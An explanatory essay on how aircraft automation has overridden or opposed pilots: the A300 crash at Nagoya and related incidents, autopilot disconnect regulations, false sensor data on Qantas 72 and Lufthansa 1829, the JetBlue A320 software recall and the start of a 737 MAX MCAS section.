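Of these four accidents, Bilbao provides the best evidence that automation with valid data overrode a crew that was acting correctly. The flight recorder showed that both pilots pulled back, the elevator barely moved and the angle of attack was well below the limit. In Airbus's simulations, older software behaved differently in the same wind, and the investigators named the protection as the cause. Airbus had little reason to invent a result that implicated its own software, and it then removed the term responsible.

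The Warsaw interlock did more harm, since two people died, but it's a less clear example because a slower landing with less tailwind would have needed much less runway. On the Hudson, the computers weakened a reasonable command, but speed mattered more. Gottröra provides the weakest evidence on the test's third question, whether the crew's command would have changed the outcome.

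## Autopilots that fought the pilot's hands

Pilots can switch off an autopilot with a button, unlike the alpha protection at Bilbao, but some crews have pushed against the autopilot instead. On April 26, 1994, the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R did this for half a minute while approaching Nagoya, Japan. The aircraft stalled and crashed about a minute later, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

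### Stabilizer against elevator

On an A300-600, the autopilot moves the elevator first, and the stabilizer follows after a short delay, according to the German Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation's *Investigation Report 5x011-0/02* (2004). The stabilizer then carries the steady load and the aircraft is in trim, meaning it holds its pitch without force on the control column.

On the A300-600, a pilot could push the column forward while the autopilot was commanding a climb. A strong enough push mechanically separated the autopilot from the elevator but left it in control of the stabilizer. The push kept the aircraft below the autopilot's target path, so the autopilot kept tilting the stabilizer to raise the nose.

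A simplified equation for the moment, or turning effect, shows why this is dangerous:

M ≈ kV²(r·s − e) + T·d

A positive M raises the nose. The stabilizer has moved s degrees nose-up from its balanced position, the elevator has moved e degrees nose-down, and r is the degrees of elevator needed to cancel one degree of stabilizer. V is the airspeed, k is a constant, T is any added thrust, and d is how far the engines sit below the aircraft's centre of gravity.

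As long as the pilot's push on the column moves the elevator enough to offset the stabilizer, the aircraft seems to fly normally, although the column is heavy. Once the elevator can't move far enough to do that, the nose rises even though the pilot is still pushing.

The stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, according to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's report on the Nagoya crash, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996). With these proportions, it probably takes around 1.5 to 2 degrees of elevator to cancel each degree of stabilizer movement. The stabilizer at Nagoya moved 7 degrees, which would have taken roughly 10 to 14 degrees of elevator to cancel. When the stabilizer reached its limit, the elevator was only 8.5 degrees nose-down.

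Pushing harder can hold the nose down for a few more seconds, but it keeps the aircraft away from the autopilot's path, so the stabilizer keeps moving. It also uses up elevator travel that the pilot will need later. If the pilot relaxes the push, the nose rises sharply. Disconnecting the autopilot stops the stabilizer but leaves it where it is, so the pilot must also trim it back.

Adding thrust makes matters worse because it also pushes the nose up. The tail surfaces also lose power with the square of the airspeed, while the turning effect of the thrust doesn't depend on speed in this way. Slowing from 137 to 115 knots, as the Nagoya aircraft did in about 12 seconds, makes the elevator about 30 percent less powerful. (MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX, also acted through the stabilizer.)

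### Three earlier incidents

Airbus had already seen this happen three times. The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes an A300 that reached its selected altitude of 4,200 feet during an approach in March 1985. The autopilot began to hold that altitude, but the crew pushed on the column to continue descending. The stabilizer ran to its nose-up limit, and the aircraft later pitched up to 24 degrees before the crew recovered.

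In January 1989, the captain of an A300 approaching Helsinki accidentally triggered the go-around levers at about 860 feet, then pushed on the controls against the autopilot. The captain disconnected it, but then selected go-around thrust with the stabilizer still out of position. The aircraft pitched up more than 35 degrees and slowed to 94 knots. The captain recovered by turning the manual trim wheel, which moves the stabilizer directly.

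The most violent incident involved an Interflug A310, a smaller relative of the A300, at Moscow on February 11, 1991. Air traffic control told the crew to go around, and they selected go-around mode at about 1,275 feet. The pilot pushed the column to reduce the nose-up attitude, which moved the elevator to 14 degrees nose-down, while the autopilot moved the stabilizer to 12 degrees nose-up.

At about 1,500 feet, the autopilot switched to a mode for levelling off, and the pilot's continued push disconnected it. The aircraft was badly out of trim and its engines were at high thrust. It pitched up to about 88 degrees, slowed to 30 knots and stalled at roughly 4,300 feet. It then fell to about 1,400 feet and climbed steeply again. This happened four times, and the last climb reached 11,755 feet.

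The crew of the Airbus A310 thought the autopilot was still on and did not realise what position the stabilizer was in. They regained control after reducing thrust in a dive and then accidentally operating the nose-down trim switch. All 109 people on board survived, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Incident Airbus A310-304 D-AOAC, Monday 11 February 1991*.

Height probably saved the people on the A310. It fell about 2,900 feet after its first stall, while the aircraft at Nagoya never got higher than about 1,730 feet.

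### Nagoya, April 26, 1994

The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at night in good visibility, when he accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. This lever, which selects a go-around, sits below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots operate it with the same finger movement they use to grip the knob or reduce thrust. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission thought he might have mistaken it for the autothrottle disconnect button or caught it while adjusting the thrust.

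The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed the mistake within five seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it", probably meaning the go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, somebody engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not determine who engaged them, but thought the crew probably wanted help returning to the approach path. The autopilots engaged in go-around mode instead.

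The table gives pressure altitudes, which were about 140 feet greater than the aircraft's height above the ground.

| Seconds after go lever | Altitude (feet) | Stabilizer (nose-up) | Elevator (nose-down) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,070 | 5.3° | 0–1° | First officer triggers the go lever |
| 13 | 1,040 | 5.3° | 3.5° | Both autopilots engage |
| 32 | 880 | 12.3° | 8.5° | Stabilizer reaches its limit |
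| 52 | 570 | 12.3° | 9.9° | Alpha floor applies full thrust |
| 58 | About 500 | 12.3° | Column pushed fully forward | Captain takes over |
| 66 | 600 | 12.3° | Column still fully forward | Captain selects go-around thrust |

The first officer kept pushing, and the captain told him to push more. He also seems to have operated the electric trim switch three times, probably to relieve the force on the column, but the switch had no effect while the autopilots were engaged. For about ten seconds the elevator offset the stabilizer, and the aircraft began to descend. Then the nose started to rise.

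The captain told the first officer twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. The crew probably pressed the button for landing mode, but that could not cancel go-around mode. They would first have had to select other modes for both the vertical and the sideways path. This is an example of mode confusion, in which pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

The first officer disconnected the autopilots after 44 seconds, but the stabilizer stayed at its limit. He told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

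Eight seconds later, the angle of attack passed 11.5 degrees and alpha floor applied full thrust. Airbus had designed this function to prevent stalls, but at Nagoya it helped cause one. With the stabilizer fully nose-up, the added thrust pushed the nose up further, and the aircraft began to climb.

The captain took over, pushed the column fully forward and briefly reduced thrust, apparently still hoping to land. When the nose kept rising, he decided to go around and added thrust again, with pitch already at 21.5 degrees. He operated the trim switch only intermittently, which suggested to the investigators that he did not know what position the stabilizer was in. The crew also retracted the flaps, which probably increased the pitch-up.

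The pitch reached nearly 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled, climbed a little further and then fell, hitting the ground 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the go lever.

The crew could probably have saved the aircraft by trimming even after the autopilots were off. The stabilizer had taken 17 seconds to move 7 degrees to its limit, and later it moved back 3.5 degrees in six seconds. At those rates, a full correction would have taken roughly 12 to 17 seconds. The crew had 22 seconds between disconnecting the autopilots and selecting go-around thrust. Alpha floor would have made the recovery harder, but the main obstacle was that neither pilot seems to have known what was wrong.

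### A modification that Airbus only recommended

After the 1985 incident, Airbus changed the A300-600 so that a force of more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) on the control column would disconnect the autopilot. French authorities approved the change in 1988, and the Nagoya aircraft was built with it. But the change didn't apply in go-around mode or in the final part of an automatic landing below 400 feet. Airbus may have wanted to keep pilots from accidentally disconnecting the autopilot near the ground, which is also why the FAA accepts higher disconnect forces there.

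The incidents at Helsinki and Moscow both happened in go-around mode. On June 24, 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin that extended the disconnect function to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classified the bulletin as "Recommended", one level below "Mandatory".

China Airlines received the bulletin in July 1993 and decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair. None needed repair before the crash nine months later. The airline had six spare computers for its six aircraft, so it could probably have started sooner. However, the manufacturer's workshop in Singapore did not begin these modifications until December 1993.

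The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the aircraft from getting so far out of trim. That conclusion is very likely correct, because the autopilots engaged roughly 900 feet above the ground, above the 400-foot cutoff. The first officer would still have had to push the column with more than 15 kilograms of force, but its strong resistance suggests that he did.

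The airline was wrong to wait, but its decision was understandable given how the bulletin was classified. Airbus knew much more about the danger. It had told airlines about the three incidents without adequately explaining their shared technical cause. The commission criticised both Airbus and the French authorities for acting too slowly.

After the crash, regulators acted much faster. The FAA says France required changes to the flight manual and computers in August 1994. In November, the FAA gave US operators 60 days to modify their computers.

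### Two commands from one crew

The test from the first section starts with what the crew commanded, and at Nagoya the crew gave two conflicting commands. The first officer's push commanded a descent, while the go-around mode commanded a climb. The crew had selected that mode by accident, but someone in the cockpit then engaged the autopilots while it was active.

The autopilots followed the mode and moved the stabilizer against the first officer's push. The recorded angles of the two surfaces leave little doubt that this overrode him, first weakening the effect of his command and eventually reversing it.

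Continuing the approach was a reasonable choice. The pilots could see the runway, the weather was good and the aircraft was only slightly high. A go-around would also have been safe. Either would probably have worked on its own, but the design dangerously let the pilots continue the approach while the autopilots flew a go-around. The crew prolonged the conflict by pushing on the controls instead of disconnecting the autopilots. The autopilots had been off for 56 seconds when the aircraft crashed.

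#### How the investigators divided the causes

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Causes* (1996) lists 12 factors without ranking them. Five concern the crew, who engaged the autopilots in the wrong mode, kept pushing on the controls, took over too late, lost track of the situation and coordinated poorly. Three concern the aircraft: the stabilizer could move against the elevator, no warning alerted the crew to this, and alpha floor added thrust at the worst time. Two others are that the aircraft lacked the modification and that the modification had been given low priority.

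The other two factors each combine design and crew error. The first officer triggered the go lever by accident, but its position made this possible. The pilots also misunderstood the autopilot, partly because the manual was unclear. It described pushing against the autopilot as a protection against malfunctions, but also included a warning not to do so when the autopilot was working normally.

About half of the causes listed by the Japanese investigation concern the aircraft or the modification, which doesn't support the FAA's statement very well that the investigation focused primarily on crew error.

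Airbus originally planned a sound, called the "whooler", that would play whenever the stabilizer kept moving. British regulators complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings, so Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command mode. The autopilots were in that mode at Nagoya, so the crew did not hear it. They still had position indicators and turning trim wheels beside the centre console, but these were outside their normal view and the cockpit was dark.

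The pilots had probably learned misleading lessons as well. An A300 pilot could safely help the autopilot with a push while it was capturing the approach path. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, on which he may have learned that pilots could overpower the autopilot. The checklist for his simulator course had no exercise on misusing the autopilot during a go-around. The first officer's instructor had ticked off this exercise in 1992, but the investigators could not establish what the first officer had practised.

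In its *Safety Recommendations* (1996), the commission asked China Airlines for better training but warned that training has limits, because people think less clearly under stress and crews rarely practise unusual mode changes. The commission therefore asked Airbus to let pilots regain control by applying enough force at any height and in any phase of flight. This went further than the 1993 modification, which did not cover flight below 400 feet.

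### Modes that changed without a command

At Paris Orly on September 24, 1994, a TAROM A310 changed mode without a direct command from its crew, unlike at Nagoya, where someone had touched the lever that selected a go-around. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Loss of control Accident Airbus A310-325 YR-LCA, Saturday 24 September 1994*, which quotes the French investigators, the approach was too fast and the crew extended the flaps too early. This activated the speed protection, and the autothrottle increased thrust.

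Thrust increased even though the aircraft was already too fast, probably because the crew had already selected the higher altitude for a possible go-around and the new mode commanded a climb towards it. The captain did not understand the change, and the crew could not contain the resulting pitch-up with the elevators. They eventually regained control, and everyone survived. The investigators attributed the pitch manoeuvres to the captain's reaction, so this is a weaker example of an override than Nagoya.

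An autothrottle can also move the thrust levers against the pilot's hand. The FAA describes an Air France Boeing 747-400 landing in Tahiti on September 13, 1993, when the automation started a go-around the pilot didn't want. The pilot held the thrust levers back, but one slipped free and moved to full forward thrust. The pilot then used reverse thrust on the other engines, and the aircraft swerved off the runway into a lagoon. Everyone got out, with four minor injuries. The pilot was right to resist an unwanted go-around so close to the runway, but disconnecting the autothrottle would have been much safer than holding the levers.

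### What the rules now require

When Airbus certified the A300-600R, the applicable US rule was *Automatic pilot system* (1978), in the Code of Federal Regulations. It required a quick way to disconnect the autopilot and barred hazardous changes in flight path, assuming the pilot responded within a reasonable time. It didn't specifically address a pilot who pushed against an engaged autopilot.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004) proposed a new version of section 25.1329, which took effect in May 2006. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA developed it with European regulators, so the US and European standards are closely aligned. Under paragraph (l), as published in the eCFR in June 2026, the autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew pushes or pulls against it. Paragraph (m) applies a similar requirement to the thrust levers, and paragraph (i) requires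 clear displays of the current mode and any mode changes.

In its 2014 guidance, the FAA recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes against it, but the rule doesn't require this. The FAA also accepts autopilots that stay engaged if pushing against them is safe, including when the pilot suddenly lets go of the controls. Manufacturers may reduce the hazard with an alert and a crew procedure. Under a principle the FAA calls "bark before bite", a warning should come before the aircraft gets so far out of trim that disconnecting the autopilot would cause a violent movement.

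A similar conflict happened 20 years after Nagoya. *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* (2024), a report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes how lightning struck a Saab 2000 turboprop near Shetland, Scotland, on December 15, 2014, and its pilots wrongly thought the autopilot had disconnected. The commander pulled back to raise the nose while the autopilot trimmed it down to return to the selected altitude. The aircraft pitched 19 degrees nose-down and descended at up to 9,500 feet per minute, coming within 1,100 feet of the sea before climbing away.

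On the Saab 2000, pilots could not disconnect the autopilot by pushing or pulling on the column or by using the trim switch. The FAA said in 2016 that it knew of no other airliner without at least one of three safeguards: an autopilot that disconnects when the pilot applies force to the column, one that disconnects when the pilot uses the trim switch, or a device that stops the automatic trim or disconnects the autopilot when the pilot opposes it. European regulators at first thought it would be excessive to make the Saab's autopilot disconnect in response to force, but they issued a safety directive for the aircraft in 2018. In 2022, British regulators ordered a change to the BAe 146 so that using the electric trim switch would always disconnect its autopilot.

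The AAIB wanted regulators to accept only autopilot designs that disconnect when the pilot applies significant force and never trim against the pilot. European guidance now advises against automatic trim that opposes the crew in a way that causes unacceptable movement, but still allows an alert and a procedure as a remedy. EASA argues that some autopilots have no force sensors, and that manufacturers must show the alert comes early enough for a safe recovery.

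The AAIB rated this response "Not Adequate". Its objection is strong, because a startled pilot will naturally pull or push before working through a procedure, and the written caution in the A300 manual did not prevent the Nagoya crash. Automatic disconnection also has a drawback, since a knock on the controls could disconnect the autopilot near the ground. It also has to happen early. At Moscow, the autopilot disconnected after the stabilizer had reached an extreme position, which let the aircraft pitch up.

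In June 2024, the FAA told the AAIB that it had adopted the recommendation in the final version of its revised guidance. The AAIB was waiting to see whether the new wording would rule out trim that opposes the pilot, regardless of any accompanying alerts or procedures. The FAA now lists the revision, Change 2, as active guidance.

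## Flight computers acting on false data

At Bilbao, the measurements were correct but alpha protection applied an unsuitable rule to them. False measurements can make flight computers lower the nose to prevent a stall that isn't happening, even after the pilots disconnect the autopilot.

The pilots' main remedy is to change the data the computers receive, usually by switching off the unit that supplies the false values. They must first diagnose the fault correctly, which may take more time than they have.

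### How computers choose between three sensors

A function that relies on one angle-of-attack sensor, as MCAS originally did on the Boeing 737 MAX, can't check that sensor against another. Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement, but not which sensor is wrong. With three, the computers can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two, a method engineers call voting.

One simple way to limit the effect of a faulty sensor is to use the middle value from three sensors. If two are accurate, the middle value is within the range of their readings, however wrong the third is. Averaging all three is less robust because the result includes a third of the faulty sensor's error.

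The Airbus A330's flight control computers used another method for angle of attack, normally averaging sensors 1 and 2 and using sensor 3 as a check. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, and the other two are on the right. If the aircraft flies slightly sideways, the two sides give different readings, and the middle of the three readings tends to come from the right. Averaging one sensor from each side reduces this bias, but it also passes on half of any error in sensor 1 or 2 unless a separate filter catches it.

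The table shows how the methods compare when the true angle is 2 degrees. The sensor readings are invented.

| Readings from sensors 1, 2 and 3 | Average of all three | Middle value | Average of 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°, 2°, 2° | 2° | 2° | 2° |
| 50°, 2°, 2° | 18° | 2° | 26° |
| 4.5°, 4.5°, 2° | 3.7° | 4.5° | 4.5° |

None of these methods gives the right answer when two sensors agree on a wrong value. Voting relies on sensors failing independently, but identical sensors in the same cold, wet air may fail together.

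### Qantas 72: spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On October 7, 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated the upset that followed, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) summarises the final report.

The aircraft had three air data inertial reference units, which process sensor readings and send them to other systems. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began mixing brief false values, or spikes, with its normal output. The autopilot disconnected two seconds later. The crew then received stall and overspeed warnings, and the speed and height on the captain's display fluctuated. The first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so the captain used those to fly the aircraft.

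The flight control computers had a filter for bad angle-of-attack data. If sensor 1 or 2 differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored earlier value for 1.2 seconds, so a single spike did no harm. But FlightGlobal explained that the computers treated another spike as valid if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended.

An A330 normally cruises at an angle of attack of 2 to 3 degrees. If a 50-degree spike like the one in the table got past the filter, the computers would respond as if the aircraft were stalling or about to stall.

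At 12:42:27, two minutes after the first spikes, the computers moved the elevators and the nose dropped abruptly to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain immediately pulled back, but according to the ATSB, the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds, during which it lost about 150 feet. It then responded normally. In all, it descended 690 feet in 23 seconds before climbing back to 37,000 feet.

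The recorder showed a peak of −0.80 g near the aircraft's centre of gravity, and the rear of the cabin probably experienced more than −1.2 g. At those loads, anyone without a seat belt accelerates towards the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 passengers were seated with their belts unfastened, and their injury rate was much higher than that of passengers wearing belts.

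The second pitch-down came 2 minutes and 41 seconds after the first and was milder. The aircraft reached 3.5 degrees nose-down and descended 400 feet. The captain pulled back on the controls, but this again had no effect for at least two seconds.

#### What the captain could do

The captain could not stop the commands, but he could recover after each one ended. He disconnected the autothrust in case the false data affected the engines, and trimmed the aircraft by hand because the automatic trim had stopped working. The crew feared another pitch-down and diverted to Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, where they landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

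By then the danger had probably passed. The computers' internal checks had detected several discrepancies, and three seconds after the second pitch-down began, the system switched to alternate law, a backup set of control laws without high angle-of-attack protection. The crew could not easily work out what had happened, because new fault messages kept scrolling across the display and the false warnings continued.

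Switching off the air data part of unit 1 would have removed the false readings. But the early fault message concerned only the unit's inertial part, which measures the aircraft's motion and attitude, and no procedure called for switching off both. Airbus issued such a procedure eight days later. On December 27, 2008, the crew of another Qantas A330 with the same fault followed it and shut down the air data part within 28 seconds. The crew of Qantas 72 had two minutes before the first pitch-down, so the procedure would very probably have prevented that pitch-down.

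This was a clear but brief override. The captain commanded nose-up, but the computers held the nose down even though the aircraft was nowhere near a stall. The test's third question, whether the crew's command would have been safer, is much easier to answer here than at Habsheim.

#### Where the spikes came from

The ATSB found that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but could not establish why. A high-energy particle from the atmosphere might have disturbed a chip, though there was too little evidence to confirm this. The investigators thought software errors, hardware faults and electromagnetic interference were unlikely causes.

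The fault is known to have occurred three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in the same unit. That suggests a few units had an unusual weakness, which fits the ATSB's view.

All three cases also happened off Western Australia, where a naval communication station near Learmonth was an obvious possible cause. About 29 percent of Qantas's A330 flights passed within 1,500 kilometres of the town. If the faults had struck three of these A330 flights at random, the chance that all three would have passed that close would be about 2 percent (0.29³). This is suggestive, but it's easy to find a pattern in three events after the fact, and the ATSB had several lines of evidence against interference from the station.

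The missing protection against repeated spikes is better understood. Airbus developed the flight control system in 1991 and 1992, and its peer reviews, safety assessment, tests and simulations did not reveal the flaw. One pitch-down accident in more than 28 million flight hours was within the rate that regulators accepted for a "hazardous" failure, the category below "catastrophic". The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely.

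Airbus removed the 1.2-second memory. According to the ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it also checks each sensor for inconsistent or oscillating readings. If it finds a problem, it rejects the affected air data unit for the rest of the flight. This handles intermittent faults much better, because a unit that briefly returns to normal stays rejected. Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009.

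False data can also affect aircraft with soft limits. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 northwest of Perth pitched up without a command after its air data and inertial unit treated readings from a failed accelerometer as valid. The ATSB attributed this to a software design problem in the unit, which came from a different manufacturer.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors

The Qantas fault affected one of three units, which voting should have been able to handle. On November 5, 2014, two angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at nearly the same reading just after the aircraft left Bilbao with 109 people on board, according to the German investigators' interim report (BFU, 2015).

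The sensors are small vanes that turn with the airflow. About eight minutes after take-off, as the aircraft climbed through 19,500 feet in air at −35 °C, vanes 1 and 2 stopped moving. They kept indicating about 4.5 degrees for more than an hour and a half.

That reading was harmless at first, but the threshold for alpha protection falls as Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. The aircraft accelerated as it climbed, and by Mach 0.675 the threshold had fallen to 4.2 degrees, 0.3 degrees below the false reading.

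While the autopilot was on, alpha protection would not activate until the reading was one degree above the threshold. The co-pilot noticed an irregularity on the speed display and disconnected the autopilot, which removed that margin. The protection came on at once and started the dive. Disconnecting the autopilot was a sensible response, and doing so early would have helped the crew at Nagoya.

Alpha protection normally stops lowering the nose once the angle of attack has fallen far enough. The vanes were frozen, so the reading did not fall and the computers kept commanding nose-down. The co-pilot gradually pulled the stick back, up to three-quarters of its travel, but the nose still dropped from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the aircraft descended at 4,000 feet per minute.

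About 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the commander took over and pulled the stick fully back. This stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where it began.

#### Why full back stick was enough

If the commanded angle of attack increases evenly from the protection's threshold, α_prot, to its maximum, α_max, as the stick moves back, the fraction of a full pull needed to match the frozen reading is:

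f = (α_frozen − α_prot)/(α_max − α_prot)

When the protection came on, the maximum was 5.8 degrees, so the pilots needed to pull the stick back by (4.5 − 4.2)/(5.8 − 4.2), or about 19 percent, to stop the computers from commanding more nose-down. The aircraft sped up as it descended, which lowered both limits and increased the pull required. At Mach 0.79, the crew had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to stay level.

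If the limits were still 1.6 degrees apart, a two-thirds pull implies that the maximum had fallen to about 5 degrees, only about half a degree above the frozen reading. At a somewhat higher Mach number, even full back stick would have commanded an angle below the frozen reading, and the nose would have kept falling. This rough estimate agrees with Airbus's later warning that full back stick might not stop such a descent.

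The computers also rejected the one good sensor. They compared each reading with the average of all three. If the true angle is α and two sensors are frozen at F, the average is (2F + α)/3, so the good sensor differs from it by two-thirds of |α − F| and the frozen ones by only one-third. The good sensor therefore always reaches the rejection threshold first. About a minute after the autopilot disconnected, the computers rejected the unit connected to sensor 3, the good one. They had not been using that sensor to calculate the control commands, because they used only sensors 1 and 2 while both were available.

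#### Fifty-five minutes to find the right switch

The crew searched the quick reference handbook but found no procedure for their situation. They could not engage the autopilot, and the protection limited the nose-up trim, so one pilot had to keep pulling back. They reset two other flight computers without success and exchanged text messages with the airline's technicians.

The technicians first suggested switching off air data unit 3, the one with the good sensor, if necessary. Switching it off changed nothing, so the crew turned it back on. After examining the readings that the aircraft had transmitted, the technicians realised that sensors 1 and 2 might have frozen. At 8:59 a.m., 55 minutes after the descent began, the crew switched off unit 2.

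With unit 3 already rejected and unit 2 off, the flight controls changed to alternate law and alpha protection ended. The crew no longer had to hold the stick back, and the autopilot worked again. They continued to their destination and landed safely, with no injuries.

The computers weakened and at first reversed the pilots' nose-up commands, although the aircraft was not about to stall. The pilots could still stop the descent, but the computers kept interfering with their commands. An override switch like the one Rogers described on the Boeing 777 could probably have ended the interference within seconds of the pilots recognising the problem, whereas the Qantas pitch-downs were too short for any switch to help once they had begun.

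Airbus had some warning that two vanes could freeze together. It had happened on an A320 near Perpignan, France, in 2008, after water entered the sensors during rinsing, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In that accident, by contrast, the protection did not act and the aircraft slowed to a stall. The manufacturer of the Lufthansa sensors examined all three in the presence of German investigators and found no contamination or defect that would explain the blockage.

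On December 9, 2014, EASA issued emergency directive 2014-0266-E for the A320 family. It required airlines to add an Airbus emergency procedure to the flight manual and tell their crews about it before their next flight. The procedure was to switch off two of the three air data units to put the aircraft into alternate law. EASA issued a similar directive for the A330 and A340.

This gave pilots an indirect way to take final authority. They had to recognise a false activation, remove data from the computers and fly without the protection. The procedure was still a large improvement on having none, and Airbus described it as provisional while it worked on a permanent solution.

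### JetBlue 1230: a computer fault without a contest

On October 30, 2025, a flight control computer fault pitched a JetBlue A320 nose-down. The pilots were not flying by hand, so the fault did not override their inputs, and the autopilot corrected the flight path.

The aircraft was flying from Cancún, Mexico, to Newark with 124 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost about 100 feet, according to the NTSB's account, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, Florida. An early NTSB notice listed only 10 injuries.

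The disturbance lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary US information in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a summary by the French investigation bureau, BEA. The aircraft could have lost 100 feet in that time by accelerating smoothly downwards at about 0.6 g for the first half and slowing its descent at the same rate for the second, which would not have lifted people from their seats. The injuries suggest that part of the movement was much sharper.

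An A320 has two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which help control pitch and roll. In its fault report to the FAA, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue identified ELAC 2 as the cause. The airline replaced it. Preliminary US information indicated that the pitch-down probably happened while control was switching between the ELACs.

#### The recall

On November 28, 2025, Airbus told airlines to replace or modify ELACs running software version L104. EASA's *AD 2025-0268-E* (2025) made this mandatory before the next flight after November 29, with the earlier L103+ version as the replacement. Airlines could make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where they could do the work. The agency warned that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure.

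News reports, including Kammel and Philip's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025), put the number of aircraft that might need the fix at about 6,000. Most of the repairs were quick. Newer aircraft only had to go back to the previous software, which took a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. Some older ones needed new hardware. Airbus confirmed that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting for the fix by the following Monday, according to Nation Thailand's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare*.

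The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 US aircraft but estimated that only about 550 might need the work. It estimated labour at $255 per aircraft, but the cost of parts was unknown.

#### Did solar radiation cause it?

Airbus (2025) said its analysis of the incident showed that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". It told airlines that ELACs running L104 were vulnerable to solar flares. This is plausible because an energetic particle can change a value stored in a chip without permanently damaging the chip.

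The regulators' account is more cautious. The emergency directive described an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor, and so does its replacement, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which does not mention radiation. Passengers who sued JetBlue and Airbus dispute the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. They point to the switchover between ELACs and allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring autopilot problem before the descent.

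The switchover doesn't rule out radiation. Corrupted data could have caused the ELAC fault, which could then have triggered the switchover. The plaintiffs also have an interest in blaming a cause that JetBlue could have foreseen, while a rare burst of radiation is more convenient for Airbus.

The evidence for a software weakness is fairly strong, since Airbus recalled thousands of aircraft because of it and many needed only a return to the older software. There is much weaker evidence that radiation triggered this incident. A particle strike may leave no physical trace, so investigators may never be able to confirm one, as with Qantas 72.

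The NTSB released its preliminary report on January 29, 2026. It has examined the ELACs with their manufacturer, Thales, in France and sent other components to their makers for testing. In its published account, the NTSB mentions Airbus's concern that the ELAC software design may have contributed, but it gives no final cause and describes the investigation as ongoing.

EASA's replacement directive took effect on July 22, 2026. It keeps the ban on L104 for affected aircraft, allows later approved ELACs as well as L103+, and gives airlines seven days to amend the flight manuals for those aircraft.

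## The Boeing 737 MAX

The Qantas and Lufthansa aircraft each had three angle-of-attack sensors, and false readings still reached their flight controls. The Boeing 737 MAX had two, and its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically trimmed the nose down, used only one of them on any given flight. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

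### Why Boeing added MCAS

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted further forward. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produce lift ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity, which pushes the nose up. The pilot then needs less additional force on the control column to raise the nose further, when the column should be getting heavier. MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down to restore that heaviness, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' account of the first crash.

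Boeing intended MCAS for rare conditions in which a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and a high angle of attack. The company also wanted the MAX to handle like the older 737, so that airlines would not have to retrain their pilots in a simulator. The flight manual and the training did not mention MCAS.

Boeing had chosen soft limits for the 777 so that pilots could override them. Strangely, it then gave the MAX a function that worked against a pilot's pull on the control column, and did not tell pilots about it.

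MCAS also weakened an older safeguard. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped any nose-down movement of the stabilizer. This guarded against the pilot and the stabilizer working against each other, as they had in the A300 crash at Nagoya. MCAS had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled that cutoff whenever MCAS was active. Pilots could still stop the stabilizer with the trim switches under their thumbs, or by using two cutout switches beside the thrust levers to disconnect power to its motor.

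### How small corrections fell behind

KNKT describes the original logic, which ran in this order:

1. One of the two flight control computers was in charge of each flight, and it took the angle of attack from the vane on its own side.
2. If that reading passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down by up to about 2.5 degrees.
3. If a pilot used the thumb switches, the movement stopped or reversed.
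4. If the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS activated again.

Boeing assumed that pilots would use the thumb switches to bring the aircraft fully back into trim. The software did not check whether they had, so each new activation started from wherever the pilot had stopped. It would therefore have activated only once if the pilot never touched the switches, but even a small correction allowed it to activate again.

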